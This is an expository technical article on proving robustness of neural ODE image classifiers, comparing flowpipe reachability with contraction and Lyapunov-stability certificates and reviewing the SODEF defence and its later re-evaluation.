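# Contraction and Lyapunov-stability certificates for neural ODEs as alternatives to flowpipes

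## Neural ODEs, perturbed inputs and flowpipes

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model in which a differential equation replaces the stack of hidden layers found in an ordinary neural network. The input sets a starting point, the equation moves that point for a fixed time, and the model computes its prediction from the point's final position. Researchers have used neural ODEs to classify images, forecast irregularly sampled measurements such as medical records, and imitate physical systems.

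Like other neural networks, neural ODEs can give a wrong answer when someone alters the input very slightly. Researchers try to prove, for a given model and input, that no small alteration can do this. One approach computes a region, called a flowpipe, that contains every state the altered inputs could reach. The other uses stability theory to show that the equation pulls neighbouring trajectories together, or at least does not drive them apart quickly, so that a small change at the start is still small at the end.

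### The model

The idea grew out of residual networks, a standard design in which every layer adds a correction to the state it receives: h(k+1) = h(k) + f(h(k), θ(k)), where h is the list of numbers that travels from layer to layer and θ(k) holds the trained weights of layer k. This is one step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical recipe for a differential equation, which moves a point a short way along its current velocity and then looks up the velocity again. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the limit of ever more layers and ever smaller steps and trained the resulting equation directly:

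dx/dt = f(x, t).

Here x is the state, and the vector field f is a trained network that assigns a velocity to every state at every time. A numerical solver computes x(T) from x(0). On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the model in "Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" misclassified 0.42% of the test set with 0.22 million parameters, while a residual network misclassified 0.41% with 0.60 million.

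A neural ODE classifier places the equation between an input layer and an output layer. The input layer maps the raw input to the starting state x(0). The output layer, usually linear, maps x(T), the state at time T, to one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. When the equation replaces hidden layers, the designer fixes the horizon T before training, typically at 1. In a forecasting model, T depends on how far ahead the model must predict, and the intermediate states matter as well as x(T).

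The function that takes x(0) to x(T) is the flow map. It is well defined as long as f is Lipschitz in x, meaning that f stretches distances by at most some constant factor L, so ‖f(x, t) − f(y, t)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem then guarantees a unique solution through each starting state (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025, *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*). Two trajectories therefore never merge or cross, which limits what the flow map can represent. "Augmented" neural ODEs add extra coordinates to the state so that trajectories have room to pass each other. For a linear vector field f(x) = Ax, the flow map is the matrix exponential e^(AT), but for a trained network it generally has no closed form.

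### Robustness and the certified radius

A classifier is ε-robust at an input if it assigns the same class to every input within distance ε. The distance can be measured with the Euclidean norm, which gives the total size of a change, or the maximum norm, which gives the largest change to any one coordinate, such as a pixel.

Attacks can disprove a model's robustness but cannot prove it, and for neural ODEs the gap between withstanding attacks and being provably robust is wide. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tests MNIST image classifiers on images perturbed by up to 0.1 in the maximum norm. A model trained on attacked images classified 95.4% of the test images correctly under a strong attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them, because its bounds for that model were too loose to show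 whether it was robust. Training against the verifier's own worst-case bounds raised the provable share to 89.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.2% to 95.5%.

The simplest proof of robustness uses a Lipschitz constant of the whole model, from input to scores. Write F for the vector of scores, L for its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, y for the predicted class and j for any rival. The lead of y over j is F_y − F_j, which is the inner product of F with a vector that has a 1 in place y, a −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the input a distance r changes the lead by at most √2·L·r. The lead starts at or above the margin, the gap between the top score and the next highest. It therefore stays positive for every rival as long as

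r < margin / (√2 × L).

The right-hand side is a certified radius. With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 4, it is 2/(1.414 × 4), about 0.35. *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2018) rearranges the same inequality into a training target, a margin above √2·L·ε for robustness at radius ε.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to a general p-norm by replacing √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The divisor is then 2L in the maximum norm, and the example's radius drops to 0.25. A cruder argument, which lets the top score fall by half the margin and the runner-up rise by half, gives a divisor of 2L in the Euclidean norm too. In the Euclidean norm, √2 is the best possible constant given only the margin and L, since *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives a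 Lipschitz function for which the bound is exact.

A certificate of this kind shows that the model's prediction is stable around an input, not that the prediction is correct. If the prediction is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that the model stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Papers therefore tend to report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof also holds out to a stated radius.

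Lipschitz constants multiply when functions follow one another. For a neural ODE this means

L ≤ L(input layer) × L(flow map) × L(output layer).

The constant of 4 above might be the product of factors 1, 2 and 2. For a linear layer, the factor is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is easy to compute. The flow map's factor is hard to compute, because even evaluating the map at a single point requires solving the ODE.

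### How a flowpipe works

A flowpipe follows a whole set of states through time without using a Lipschitz constant. Let D be the set of starting states, for instance everything the input layer can produce from images within ε of a given image, and let h be a short time step. The computation begins with a rough region B that no trajectory from D can leave before time h. According to *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), which describes a software tool for rigorous numerical computation, a convex set B that contains D works if it also contains D + h·f(B), the points reached by starting anywhere in D and moving for time h at any velocity that occurs in B. While a trajectory is in B, its velocity belongs to f(B), so at every moment up to h it lies between D and D + h·f(B), and therefore in B, which is convex and contains both.

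For example, suppose dx/dt = −2x, the starting set is D = [0.9, 1.1], the time step is h = 0.1, and the guessed bound is B = [0.6, 1.2]. Velocities in B range from −2.4 to −1.2, so D + h·f(B) is [0.66, 0.98]. This lies inside B, so the guess passes, and every state during the step must lie in [0.66, 1.1]. Velocities there range from −2.2 to −1.32. Multiplying these by h and adding them to D gives [0.68, 0.968], which contains the state at time 0.1. That set becomes the new D, and the computation repeats until it reaches T. The sequence of sets, one per time step, is the flowpipe.

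The example also shows how crude intervals overestimate the reachable states. The true states at time 0.1 fill [0.737, 0.901], which is narrower than the starting set, but the computed interval is wider than the starting set. The arithmetic combined the highest starting state with the slowest velocity, although in this equation the highest state has the fastest velocity. Serious tools track this dependence, commonly with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state and time plus an interval that bounds the error. Here a first-order polynomial gives x(0.1) = 0.8·x(0) plus an error between 0.0132 and 0.022, so the bound becomes [0.733, 0.902], which is nearly exact.

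Flow*, a widely used tool, builds its flowpipes from Taylor models, and its enclosures also cover floating-point rounding errors, according to *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020). One can check a candidate Taylor model with the Picard operator, which takes a guessed trajectory and returns the starting state plus the integral of the velocities along the guess. The exact solution is the only trajectory this operator leaves unchanged. If the operator maps the candidate into itself, the candidate contains the exact solution, and *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) checks this condition. Other tools, such as CORA, store the sets as zonotopes (polytopes formed by adding line segments together) or as curved generalisations of them.

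Once the flowpipe has reached T, the verifier pushes the final set through the output layer. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in the resulting set, the model is robust on the whole set of inputs. If another class scores higher at some point, the test is inconclusive, because the model may never reach that point. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, call such a method sound but incomplete because the computed set contains every reachable output and possibly some unreachable ones. This over-approximation can also grow from step to step, which is called the wrapping effect.

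Flowpipe computation does not require the neural ODE to be stable, so trajectories may diverge, oscillate or converge. The vector field only has to be regular enough for solutions to exist and for the tool to enclose its values. However, each new input needs its own flowpipe, whereas a single Lipschitz constant applies to all inputs.

Computation time rises with the dimension of the state. In the 2022 experiments of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues on a model of a damped oscillator, their fastest method took 34 seconds with no extra coordinates, 146 with one and 441 with two. With two, their three more refined methods all exceeded the two-hour limit. Flow* did not finish on any of the neural ODEs with nonlinear vector fields. Image classifiers were tractable when the differential equation inside them was linear, taking between a tenth of a second and about half an hour per image, depending on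 the size of the network.

A later theoretical result suggests that better software will not remove all of the difficulty. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies whether a trajectory of a five-dimensional neural ODE with a piecewise-affine vector field, run in discrete steps, enters a given region within a given number of steps. Deciding this exactly is NP-complete when the number of steps is written in unary, exponentially harder when it is written in binary, and undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Sound but incomplete methods, including flowpipes and Lipschitz bounds, avoid these limits only because they may answer "unknown".

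A flowpipe encloses the exact solutions of the ODE, but a deployed model returns a solver's approximation. Many solvers choose their step sizes based on the input, so a perturbation can also change the sequence of steps. Zeqiri and colleagues designed perturbations to do this and changed the sequence for 98.9% of test images on a normally trained model. They addressed the problem with a solver that can only change its step size by multiplying or dividing it by a fixed factor, so the verifier has finitely many possible sequences to cover. Stability proofs about the exact equation also don't account for the solver's approximation.

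### Equilibria and Lyapunov functions

Stability theory begins with a state at which nothing moves. An equilibrium is a state x* at which the vector field is zero, so that a trajectory starting there stays there. (The vector field should not depend on time, or should at least vanish at x* at all times.)

An equilibrium x* is stable in the sense of Lyapunov if trajectories that start close to it remain close. That is, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0) − x*‖ < δ implies ‖x(t) − x*‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories that start close enough converge to it. A frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push makes it swing forever within a small arc. With friction, it is also asymptotically stable.

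Checking either definition directly would require solving the equation. A Lyapunov function avoids this. It is a function V of the state that is zero at x*, positive elsewhere, and never increases along trajectories. Its rate of change along a trajectory is ∇V(x)·f(x), which can be computed without solving the equation. If this rate is never positive near x*, a trajectory that starts in a small sublevel set of V (the points where V is at most a given value) stays there, so x* is stable. If the rate is also strictly negative at every nearby point other than x*, V decreases to zero along nearby trajectories and x* is asymptotically stable. If ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x) for some κ > 0, V decays at least exponentially, with V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−κt)·V(x(0)).

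Take the two-dimensional system

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

with its equilibrium at the origin. The function V = x₁² + 16x₂² changes at the rate −V − (x₁ − 4x₂)², which is never above −V, so the origin is asymptotically stable and V at least shrinks by the factor e^(−t). Now follow the trajectory from (0, 1). At time 1 it stands at about (1.47, 0.37), and V has fallen from 16 to 4.3. Its ordinary Euclidean distance from the origin has meanwhile grown from 1 to 1.5. A neural ODE that stops at T = 1 reads its output at just that moment.

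Asymptotic stability concerns long-run convergence to one equilibrium. A certified radius requires a bound on the distance between two trajectories at time T, and neither trajectory has to be near an equilibrium. Control theory has notions closer to this requirement, including incremental stability, which compares trajectories with each other, and input-to-state stability, which allows for disturbances during the motion.

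### The logarithmic norm

The tool that bounds the distance between trajectories directly is the logarithmic norm, also called the matrix measure. The mathematicians Dahlquist and Lozinskii introduced it independently in 1958, as *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* (2007) recounts. For a square matrix A and a chosen norm it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h, as h falls to 0 from above.

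The matrix I + hA is one Euler step of the equation dx/dt = Ax, in other words one thin residual layer, and ‖I + hA‖ is the most by which that layer can stretch a distance. The logarithmic norm is the rate of stretching per unit of time. Unlike a norm it can be negative, when every short step shrinks distances. For the three usual norms Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, list explicit formulas, with a_ij for the entry in row i and column j:

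- 1-norm (sum of absolute values): μ₁(A) is the largest, over columns j, of a_jj + Σ_{i≠j} |a_ij|.
- 2-norm (Euclidean): μ₂(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2.
- Maximum norm: μ_∞(A) is the largest, over rows i, of a_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|.

For the system above, with rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), the values are 3, 1 and 3. Both eigenvalues are −1, so trajectories eventually converge, but the logarithmic norms are positive because trajectories can grow first. The sign depends on the norm. In the rescaled Euclidean norm √(x₁² + 16x₂²), which is the square root of the Lyapunov function, the same system has logarithmic norm −1/2.

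For a nonlinear vector field one applies μ to the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. Suppose that μ(J(x, t)) ≤ c for all states x in a convex region and all times up to T. Then any two trajectories x(t) and y(t) that stay in the region satisfy

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^(ct)‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

The proof takes a few lines. Let d = x − y. Integrating the Jacobian along the straight segment from y to x gives f(x, t) − f(y, t) = M(t)·d, where M(t) is the average of J over the segment. The logarithmic norm of an average is at most the average of the logarithmic norms, because μ is convex, so μ(M(t)) ≤ c. Over a short time h,

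‖d(t + h)‖ ≤ ‖I + hM(t)‖·‖d(t)‖ + (terms that vanish faster than h).

Subtracting ‖d(t)‖, dividing by h and letting h go to zero shows that ‖d‖ grows at a rate of at most μ(M(t))·‖d‖. This rate is at most c‖d‖, so ‖d(t)‖ ≤ e^(ct)‖d(0)‖.

In the Euclidean norm, one can avoid the Jacobian by requiring ⟨f(x, t) − f(y, t), x − y⟩ ≤ c‖x − y‖², as Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) do in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*. The smallest such c is the one-sided Lipschitz constant of f. When c is negative, the dynamics are contracting, meaning all trajectories in the region approach each other exponentially. When c is zero, they are non-expansive. In both cases, the distance between two trajectories at any time t is at most e^(ct) times their initial distance. A neural ODE stops at a finite time T, so e^(cT) is a Lipschitz constant for its flow map.

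Grönwall's estimate is older and more familiar. It uses the ordinary Lipschitz constant L of the vector field to give the bound ‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(LT)‖x(0) − y(0)‖. Because a norm discards sign, L is never negative and the factor e^(LT) is never below 1, however strongly the equation pulls trajectories together. For example, dx/dt = 5x and dx/dt = −5x both have Lipschitz constant 5, so Grönwall's factor at T = 1 is 148 for both. Their logarithmic norms are 5 and −5, which give the true factors of 148 and 0.007. *Modeling collective behaviors* (2018) notes that the logarithmic norm distinguishes forward from reverse time. Since μ(A) ≤ ‖A‖, the logarithmic norm's bound is never looser than Grönwall's, but it is not always exact. In the two-dimensional system, the largest Euclidean stretch at time 1 is 1.56, while the logarithmic norm gives 2.72 and Grönwall gives 69.

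The difference carries straight through to the certified radius. Consider the small neural ODE dx/dt = −3x + tanh(Wx), with a weight matrix W of norm 2 and T = 1. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so the Jacobian is −3I plus a matrix of norm at most 2, and its logarithmic norm is at most −1 at every state. The Lipschitz constant of the same vector field can be as large as 5. If the input and output layers contribute a factor of 4 between them and the margin is 2, the logarithmic norm certifies a radius of 0.96, Grönwall one of 0.0024. (This holds the margin fixed. A flow that draws perturbed copies of an input together also draws different inputs together, and training has to win the margin back.)

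In this example, c was easy to bound because the −3x term outweighs any contribution from W. For a general trained network, c has to hold for the worst Jacobian over every state a trajectory might visit. Even with a single layer, dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), this means maximising the logarithmic norm of DA over all diagonal matrices D whose entries are possible slopes of the activation σ. Guglielmi and colleagues treat this as an eigenvalue optimisation problem.

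## Defending a classifier with attracting equilibria

A classifier could resist small changes to an image if it had one asymptotically stable equilibrium for each class and its input layers mapped each image to a starting state near the equilibrium of the correct class. The effect of a small change would then fade as the state moved, and the output layer would receive nearly the same final state. Researchers in Singapore built two image classifiers along these lines, TisODE in 2019 and SODEF in 2021. Neither has a certified radius. The researchers measured robustness by attacking the models, which cannot prove it, and stronger attacks later lowered SODEF's measured robustness.

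### TisODE and its steady-state penalty

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, began by comparing neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks of about the same size. They altered test images that a model had classified correctly, using FGSM, an attack that takes a single step in the direction that raises the model's loss. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 in the maximum norm, the neural ODEs still classified 42.1% of the images correctly and the convolutional networks 24.0%. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, with changes of up to 5/255, the figures were 43.0% and 13.7%.

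They attributed the difference to ODE trajectories never crossing. If the state is a single number, a trajectory that starts between two others stays between them, so the distance between those two at time T limits how far a perturbation can carry it. But that distance may be large, as in the 148-fold spread of dx/dt = 5x. With two or more coordinates, a trajectory can also go around its neighbours, so they no longer confine it.

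TisODE, short for time-invariant steady neural ODE, adds a constraint that is meant to limit the spread without bounding the vector field's Lipschitz constant, which Yan and colleagues considered too difficult. They removed time from the vector field, leaving dx/dt = f(x). A trajectory that starts where another trajectory x(t) was at time s then retraces it with a head start of s. By time T it has reached x(T + s), so the two outputs differ by however far x moves between T and T + s. To keep that distance small, they added a penalty to the training loss:

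L_ss = Σ_i ‖∫ |f(x_i(t))| dt‖, with the integral running from T to 2T.

Here i runs over the training images and |·| takes the absolute value of each entry. The penalty is small when the state has almost stopped moving by time T.

The argument covers only perturbations that push the starting state forward along its own trajectory, but an attacker can push in any direction. The measured gains were modest. On MNIST, with all models also trained on noisy images, accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 rose from 71.5% for an ordinary neural ODE to 75.7% for TisODE. Under PGD, which takes many small gradient steps instead of one, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 13.2%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

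Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, object that TisODE's constraints do not imply robustness. If f = 0, the state never moves, so no trajectories cross and the penalty is zero, but the flow map is the identity and leaves every perturbation at full size. An unstable equilibrium is worse. In dx/dt = 5x, a state at exactly 0 stays there and adds nothing to the penalty, while a state slightly to one side moves away exponentially. The penalty depends on the speed along the training trajectories, but whether neighbouring states approach or separate depends on the Jacobian, which describes how the velocity changes from one state to the next.

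### How SODEF works

SODEF therefore puts conditions on the Jacobian. SODEF has the usual three parts of a neural ODE classifier. A feature extractor, usually a large image network without its last layer, computes the starting state z(0). The vector field f is a network of two fully connected layers, and the output layer is a matrix V.

Kang and colleagues compute V beforehand and do not train it. It holds one unit vector per class, and the score of a class is the inner product of its vector with z(T). They choose the vectors so that the largest cosine similarity between any two is as small as possible. For k unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most a,

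0 ≤ ‖v₁ + … + v_k‖² ≤ k + k(k − 1)a,

so a cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1). Vectors that point to the corners of a regular simplex reach this bound. With ten classes, each pair then stands at an angle of about 96 degrees. The purpose is to keep the equilibria of different classes far apart, so that each has room for a wide region of attraction. The matrix made a large difference even without the rest of the method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it raised an ordinary neural ODE's accuracy under FGSM from 12.9% to 47.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87.0% to 85.0%.

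The ODE layer must meet three conditions. J is the Jacobian of f at the feature z(0), and E is the average over the data.

- The velocity at the features is nearly zero: E‖f(z(0))‖ < ε.
- The diagonal of the Jacobian is negative: E[J_ii] < 0 for every i.
- The Jacobian is strictly diagonally dominant: E[|J_ii| − Σ_{j≠i} |J_ij|] > 0 for every i.

The first condition puts the features close to equilibria, and the other two are meant to make those equilibria attracting. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, the flow near an equilibrium behaves like the linear system dx/dt = Jx if no eigenvalue of J has a real part of zero. A linear system decays to zero from every starting state exactly when all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. (Kang and colleagues call such an equilibrium "Lyapunov-stable", but the usual term is "asymptotically stable".) Computing the eigenvalues of a large matrix throughout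 training would take a lot of computation, so they rely on the Levy–Desplanques theorem. It implies that all eigenvalues have negative real parts if every diagonal entry is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (2, −4) passes this test, and its eigenvalues are −2 and −5. Passing the test at a given state is equivalent to J having a negative logarithmic norm there in the maximum norm, so the test is a pointwise contraction condition.

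The theorem applies to one matrix at a time, however, and the conditions only constrain averages. If a diagonal entry is −5 at half the features and +1 at the other half, its average is −2, so the condition holds even though the entry has the wrong sign at the second half. The penalty used in training is looser still. It sums the diagonal entries over all coordinates, does the same with the dominance terms, and takes the exponential of each sum, so a few strongly negative rows can offset others that fail. Even so, when Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the features, all of SODEF's had negative real parts, whereas many of an ordinary neural ODE's had positive ones.

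They settled for averages because of their Lemma 3. It shows that if the features fill an open region of the feature space, as those of a continuous range of images may, no vector field can make almost all of them attracting equilibria. If f is zero at almost every point of the region, then by continuity it is zero at every point. Its derivatives there are then also zero, so J = 0 and no eigenvalue is negative. Intuitively, a perturbed feature is also a possible feature. If it too is an equilibrium, it stays where the attacker put it, and the layer has become the identity map, which is what Kang and colleagues criticized in TisODE.

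The lemma does not apply to a finite set of points. For any finite list of features, including those of an entire training set, some smooth vector field has an attracting equilibrium at each one. This helps little with new images, whose features fall between those points.

Their Theorem 4 shows that the averaged conditions can be satisfied, with at least one attracting equilibrium per class, if the features of different classes never overlap. The proof takes f(z) = −β(z − z_c) on the features of class c, which pulls them towards a chosen point z_c at rate β, and makes β small enough to keep the velocity below ε. The construction also shows that the first condition works against the other two. If features lie at an average distance of 10 from their equilibrium and ε is 0.1, then β must be below 0.01, and by T = 5 the layer has shrunk a perturbation by less than 5%. A trained model may pull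 harder, since training only penalizes high velocity and doesn't enforce the bound, but the trade-off remains.

The width of each region of attraction determines how large a perturbation the layer can undo, and the three conditions do not specify that width. Kang and colleagues considered an exact bound hard to derive, so they measured the effect by experiment. Zubov-Net, a later design, aims to shape the regions themselves. The defence also depends heavily on the feature extractor, because an attacker changes the image, and the extractor may turn a small change in it into a large change in the features. If the altered features land in another class's region of attraction, the ODE layer pulls them towards the wrong equilibrium.

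### The claim and the re-evaluation

The most demanding tests of SODEF added it to a model that was already robust. Kang and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES, a method that trains on attacked images and penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions. They froze the classifier and replaced its last layer with their ODE layer and fixed matrix, with T = 5. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of three attacks that follow the model's gradients and a fourth, Square, that only queries its outputs. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the TRADES model classified 53.69% of the images correctly, and the combination with SODEF 57.76%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.48% to 85.18%.

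*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) covers SODEF and eight other defences that run an iterative computation on each input. In SODEF, that computation is the ODE solver. Croce, Gowal and colleagues retested the defences with the original code and trained weights. The bracketed figures in the table are the base model's accuracy on the 1,000 test images they used for the TRADES comparison.

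| Base model and perturbation | Base model alone | With SODEF, as claimed | With SODEF, as retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, maximum norm 8/255 | 53.69% (53.9%) | 57.76% | 52.2% |
| TRADES, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 59.42% (59.1%) | 67.75% | 58.2% |
| WideResNet-70-16, maximum norm 8/255 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three comparisons the gain disappears, and the model with the ODE layer scores slightly below the one without it. The gap in the first row is 17 images out of 1,000, which is stronger evidence that SODEF did not help than that it did harm. The layer also roughly doubled the time to classify an image.

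The original evaluation included a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes perturbed images on one model (here the TRADES model) and feeds them to another (SODEF). The test was flawed because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image if the first model already misclassifies it or if none of the four attacks succeeds. The TRADES model misclassifies about 14.5% of clean images and classifies another 53.7% correctly even under AutoAttack, so roughly 68% of the "attacked" images that reached SODEF were unaltered. AutoAttack also does not try to make a wrong prediction more confident, so the images it did alter may have only narrowly crossed the TRADES model's decision boundary, and SODEF's boundary may not be in exactly the same place.

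Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD, a refined version of PGD, against the base model for 100 steps on every image with each of three loss functions, and kept the perturbed images whether or not they fooled the base model. They counted an image as broken if any of its perturbed versions fooled SODEF. This attack reduced SODEF's accuracy to 52.2%, compared with 60.9% for the default AutoAttack transfer on the same 1,000 images. For the larger WideResNet-70-16 model, the transferred images alone reduced accuracy to 65.02%, and also counting images broken by AutoAttack lowered it to 64.20%.

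Perturbations made for the base model work very well on SODEF, which fits the concern about regions of attraction. The two models share a feature extractor, and once a perturbation has moved the features far enough towards another class, the ODE layer evidently does not bring them back. The retested figures are upper limits on robustness, because for the TRADES model Croce and colleagues relied on transferred images and did not design an attack on the ODE layer itself.

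### Gradient masking

An attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who works on a substitute. When the substitute gives better results, the likely cause is gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples nearby but its gradients do not lead an attacker to them. The results published with SODEF already showed a sign of this. Against the TRADES model in the maximum norm, Square was the weakest of the four attacks in AutoAttack, as expected of an attack that sees only outputs. Against SODEF it was the strongest, leaving 62.2% accuracy, while the three gradient-based attacks left between 64.2% and 82.9%.

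Attracting equilibria can produce this effect by themselves. For example, dx/dt = x − x³ has attracting equilibria at −1 and 1, with a boundary between their regions at 0. An attacker must change a starting state of 0.5 by 0.5 to reach the other region, whatever the value of T. But the slope of the output with respect to the starting state falls from 0.65 at T = 1 to 0.0004 at T = 5, and to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at T = 10. The flow map approaches a step function that is flat on either side of the boundary, so a gradient computed on the flat part gives almost no indication of the boundary.

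Something similar may explain SODEF's most striking results, though nobody has shown this. Kang and colleagues placed the ODE layer on a CIFAR-100 classifier that had never trained on attacked images, and varied T. Under AutoAttack with Euclidean perturbations of 0.5, accuracy was 4.87% at T = 5, 30.66% at T = 7 and 78.80% at T = 8. They took this as a sign that the pull toward the equilibria needs time to work. But Square, AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, had left accuracy at 84.52% even without the ODE layer, so it was a poor test of this classifier. The jump at T = 8 came from the gradient-based attacks, which had easily broken the classifier before and now almost stopped working. Croce and colleagues retested only the versions built on robust CIFAR-10 models, not the CIFAR-100 ones.

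Before SODEF, *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) showed that an ODE block with a proof of Lyapunov stability can appear robust to one attack and fail against others. The block has a skew-symmetric weight matrix. Placed in the first layer of a small residual network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, it left 62.35% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.24% for the same residual network trained with TRADES. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss function, reduced the ODE model's accuracy to 0%, while the TRADES network kept 39.77%. SPSA, which estimates a direction from the model's outputs without computing gradients, reduced the ODE model's accuracy to 11.68%, while the TRADES network kept 65.97%.

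They traced the effect to the numerical solver. In a larger network, the stable block kept 71.20% accuracy under PGD with a solver that adapts its step sizes to the input, and 0% with fixed-step solvers. An ordinary neural ODE without a stability constraint showed the same pattern, at 42.69% and 0%, so Lyapunov stability cannot have caused it. They argue that the adaptive step sizes disturb the gradients that PGD follows, and that a loose error tolerance adds to the disturbance.

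This does not apply neatly to the two Singapore designs. Yan and colleagues used a fixed-step Euler solver, so adaptive steps cannot have inflated TisODE's results, and its CIFAR-100 classifier kept only 4.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. Kang and colleagues found that SODEF had nearly the same accuracy under FGSM with several solvers, including fixed-step ones, but a one-step attack is too weak to rule out masking. They cited the paper by Huang and colleagues, but their own paper is inconsistent about masking. In the main text they report that perturbed images made on a network without an ODE layer cut SODEF's accuracy from 55.59% to 34%, lower than the direct attack had managed, and name gradient masking as a possible reason. In an appendix they test a smaller version with a linear vector field, find that the direct attack lowers accuracy more than the transferred ones (to 29.2%, against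 43.9% and 51.3%), and conclude that the ODE block does not mask gradients. That result applies to the linear version, but the models in the re-evaluation had nonlinear vector fields.

Croce and colleagues thank the researchers whose defences they tested for answering questions, but they print no response from Kang and colleagues. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, particularly on entries whose standard evaluation looks unreliable. In April 2026 the leaderboard still listed SODEF at 71.28% under AutoAttack, with a best known robust accuracy of 64.20%, the figure from 2022. It ranked SODEF 16th, five places below SODEF's base model, and mentioned no reply or later retest. *FxTS-Net* (2024), which trains neural ODEs to settle within a set time, describes SODEF as imposing stability guarantees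 "to eliminate the effects of perturbations in the input" and leaves the re-evaluation out of its summary.

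## Guarantees from the sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function

Kang and colleagues wanted the state to settle at an equilibrium of the right class, but a correct prediction only requires x(T) to lie in the set of states that the output layer labels correctly. It is therefore enough to prove that trajectories reach this set or never leave it. Researchers at Caltech, and later at Sichuan University and at KTH in Stockholm, have built neural ODEs that use a sublevel set of some function V as this set.

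Let S be the set of states where V(x) ≤ c. A trajectory can leave S only by crossing its boundary, where V = c, and V would have to increase along the trajectory there. If ∇V(x)·f(x) is negative at every boundary point, no trajectory leaves S, so S is forward invariant. By Nagumo's theorem (1942), the condition can be relaxed to ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 if ∇V does not vanish on the boundary. The argument does not depend on how V behaves in the interior of S or on the horizon T, so one fixed set can replace a flowpipe's sequence of sets.

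How a perturbed input affects this proof depends on where the model uses the input. In the models described so far, the input sets only the starting state, so the vector field is the same for every input and one proof that S is invariant covers them all. We still have to show that perturbed inputs start inside S. If the input layer has Lipschitz constant L_in and V has Lipschitz constant L_V, this holds for every input within a distance (c − V(x(0)))/(L_in·L_V) of the original.

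In other models the state always starts at the same point, and the input u is a parameter of the dynamics, dx/dt = f(x, u). A perturbation then acts at every moment of the motion, and the boundary condition needs some slack to absorb it. If f has Lipschitz constant L_f with respect to u, a perturbation of size ε changes ∇V·f by at most ε·L_V·L_f. The set therefore remains invariant for all such perturbations if

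∇V(x)·f(x, u) ≤ −ε·L_V·L_f at every x with V(x) = c.

For example, take dx/dt = −2x + u with V = x², c = 1 and u = 0.5. At the boundary points x = 1 and x = −1, dV/dt is −3 and −5. Since |dV/dx| is 2 at both points and L_f is 1, the condition holds for ε up to 1.5. This bound is exact, because the equilibrium reaches the boundary at u = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The drawback of this design is that each input needs its own proof, because each has its own vector field.

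### LyaNet: the classification loss as V

Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, use the classification loss itself as V. For an image of class y, V_y(x) is the loss the model would incur if it stopped at state x and applied its output layer. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right class. If it is below log 2, about 0.69, the right class has a probability above one half and must be the prediction. (Cross-entropy reaches zero only at infinity, so in the theory they subtract a tiny constant and cut the result off at zero.)

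Ordinary training looks only at the loss at time T. LyaNet's training penalises every state at which the loss does not fall fast enough:

max{0, ∇V_y(x)·f(x, u, t) + κV_y(x)}.

If this "Lyapunov loss" is zero everywhere, the classification loss decays exponentially at rate κ or faster. Because the penalty involves one state at a time, training can sample states and times at random instead of solving the differential equation, and 500 samples sufficed even for states with 100 coordinates. For states with hundreds of thousands of coordinates, random samples rarely land where trajectories go, so a variant computes trajectories in discrete steps and applies the penalty along them.

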